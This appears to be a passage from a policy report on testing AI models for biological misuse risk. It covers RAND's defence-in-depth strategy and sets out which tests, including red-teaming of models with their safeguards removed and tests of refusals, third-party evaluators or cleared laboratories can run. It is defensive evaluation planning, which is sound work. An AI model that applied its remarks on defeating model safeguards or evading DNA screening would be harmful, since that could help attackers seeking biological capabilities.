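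Elsewhere, most rules still let companies check themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found self-assessment in 90 of 136 provisions and the option of an independent third party in 30. Tests of human uplift, which measure whether a model makes people better at dangerous work, appeared only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in AISI's 2024 approach to evaluations. A law can therefore require an independent check without requiring an uplift test.

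### RAND's biosecurity strategy and the place of testing

Better evaluation can reduce only part of the risk. In August 2026 RAND (2026) announced *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a report by Guerra and colleagues on how to prevent a biological attack that uses AI. They were concerned with catastrophes at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. They recommend nine measures, because a determined attacker could get past any one of them:

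- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and special access programmes for sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of biological materials and the customers who order them.
- Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
- Three discourage attacks through early warning, finding out who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.

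RAND's summary does not list testing among the nine measures, even though Guerra used to run that kind of work in government. Testing is useful because it helps people apply the other measures, such as deciding which models need restricted access or what misuse monitors should look for, but it does not stop an attack by itself. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed", a judgement nobody could make with much confidence without testing the models.

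Other groups do count testing as a priority in its own right. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior policymakers, recommends investing in model evaluation and safeguards alongside disease surveillance, medical countermeasures, DNA-synthesis screening and methods of tracing an attack to its source. The two lists are compatible because one covers ways to stop an attacker and the other covers what governments should fund.

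RAND's strategy distinguishes between lone attackers and states. Safeguards on a model might stop a lone person with few resources, but a state weapons programme has its own scientists and can get round limits on information and materials. RAND thinks the risk of being caught is more likely than such safeguards to deter a state.

Whether missed capabilities or leaked results are the greater risk depends on who might misuse the model. A novice might gain a lot from a dangerous capability that evaluators missed, but would be unlikely to obtain a secret government report. A foreign weapons programme would gain less from the model, but its spies might steal the report and learn which steps American experts consider difficult. Adding evaluators therefore makes more sense when novices are the main concern than when states are.

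A test of one model will never show some signs of an attack, such as one person questioning three companies' models, the example given earlier. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* makes the same point about attackers who split their orders for materials between suppliers. This is a reason to spend some of the available money on sharing warning signs, as Hersman's proposed center would, before paying a third group to repeat a test that two others have run.

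RAND also warns that several of the measures would be much less effective if the United States acted alone. The same is true of evaluation. If American officials classify a finding about a downloadable model, they may keep the warning from a foreign DNA-synthesis company while attackers can still download the model.

### Which tests need a cleared laboratory?

The cases suggest that third-party evaluators can do most biological testing of AI models, at least in the early stages. Cleared laboratories are necessary when the questions contain secrets or the work would be physically dangerous.

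| Test | Who can run it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets based on open science | Third-party evaluators | Virologists can write and mark them without secret information |
| Laboratory trials with harmless tasks | Third-party evaluators and universities | They create few hazards, and novices are easier to recruit outside a secure site |
| Tests of refusals and filters | Third-party evaluators | The skills are widely available, though evaluators should report working attacks privately |
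| Expert red-teaming of a safeguards-removed model | Third-party evaluators with strong security, or cleared laboratories | Biologists can judge the answers, but the answers may be hazardous |
| Questions based on intelligence about real attackers | Cleared laboratories | The questions would reveal secrets |
| Checks that harmless questions predict dangerous ability | Cleared laboratories | Someone has to run the hazardous questions as well |
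| Making a potentially dangerous design | Cleared laboratories with biological containment, if anyone | The product could hurt people, and other countries might mistake the work for a weapons programme |

Red-teaming a model with its safeguards removed is the hardest of these tests to assign to an evaluator. A third-party evaluator can bring in the right virologist quickly and may be able to publish the conclusion. A national laboratory can protect the answers better and compare them with what officials know about attackers. The right choice probably depends on which answers the evaluator expects to keep. A conversation about planning ordinary virology experiments does not need a classified room, but a list of successful ways to evade DNA screening might.

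The two kinds of organisation could also work in sequence. Suppose developers release 30 important models in a year. Third-party evaluators test all of them and find worrying results for six. A cleared laboratory then tests only those six with its secret questions, so the developers of the other 24 don't have to wait for it.

The third-party tests might miss something that only the secret questions would reveal, so the laboratory could also test four of the other 24 models, chosen at random. If it found a serious problem they had missed, the third-party evaluators would know that their tests had a gap, even if officials could not tell them exactly where. Four models would be too few to give a reliable miss rate in one year, but after several years officials could begin to replace the invented numbers in the calculation with real ones.
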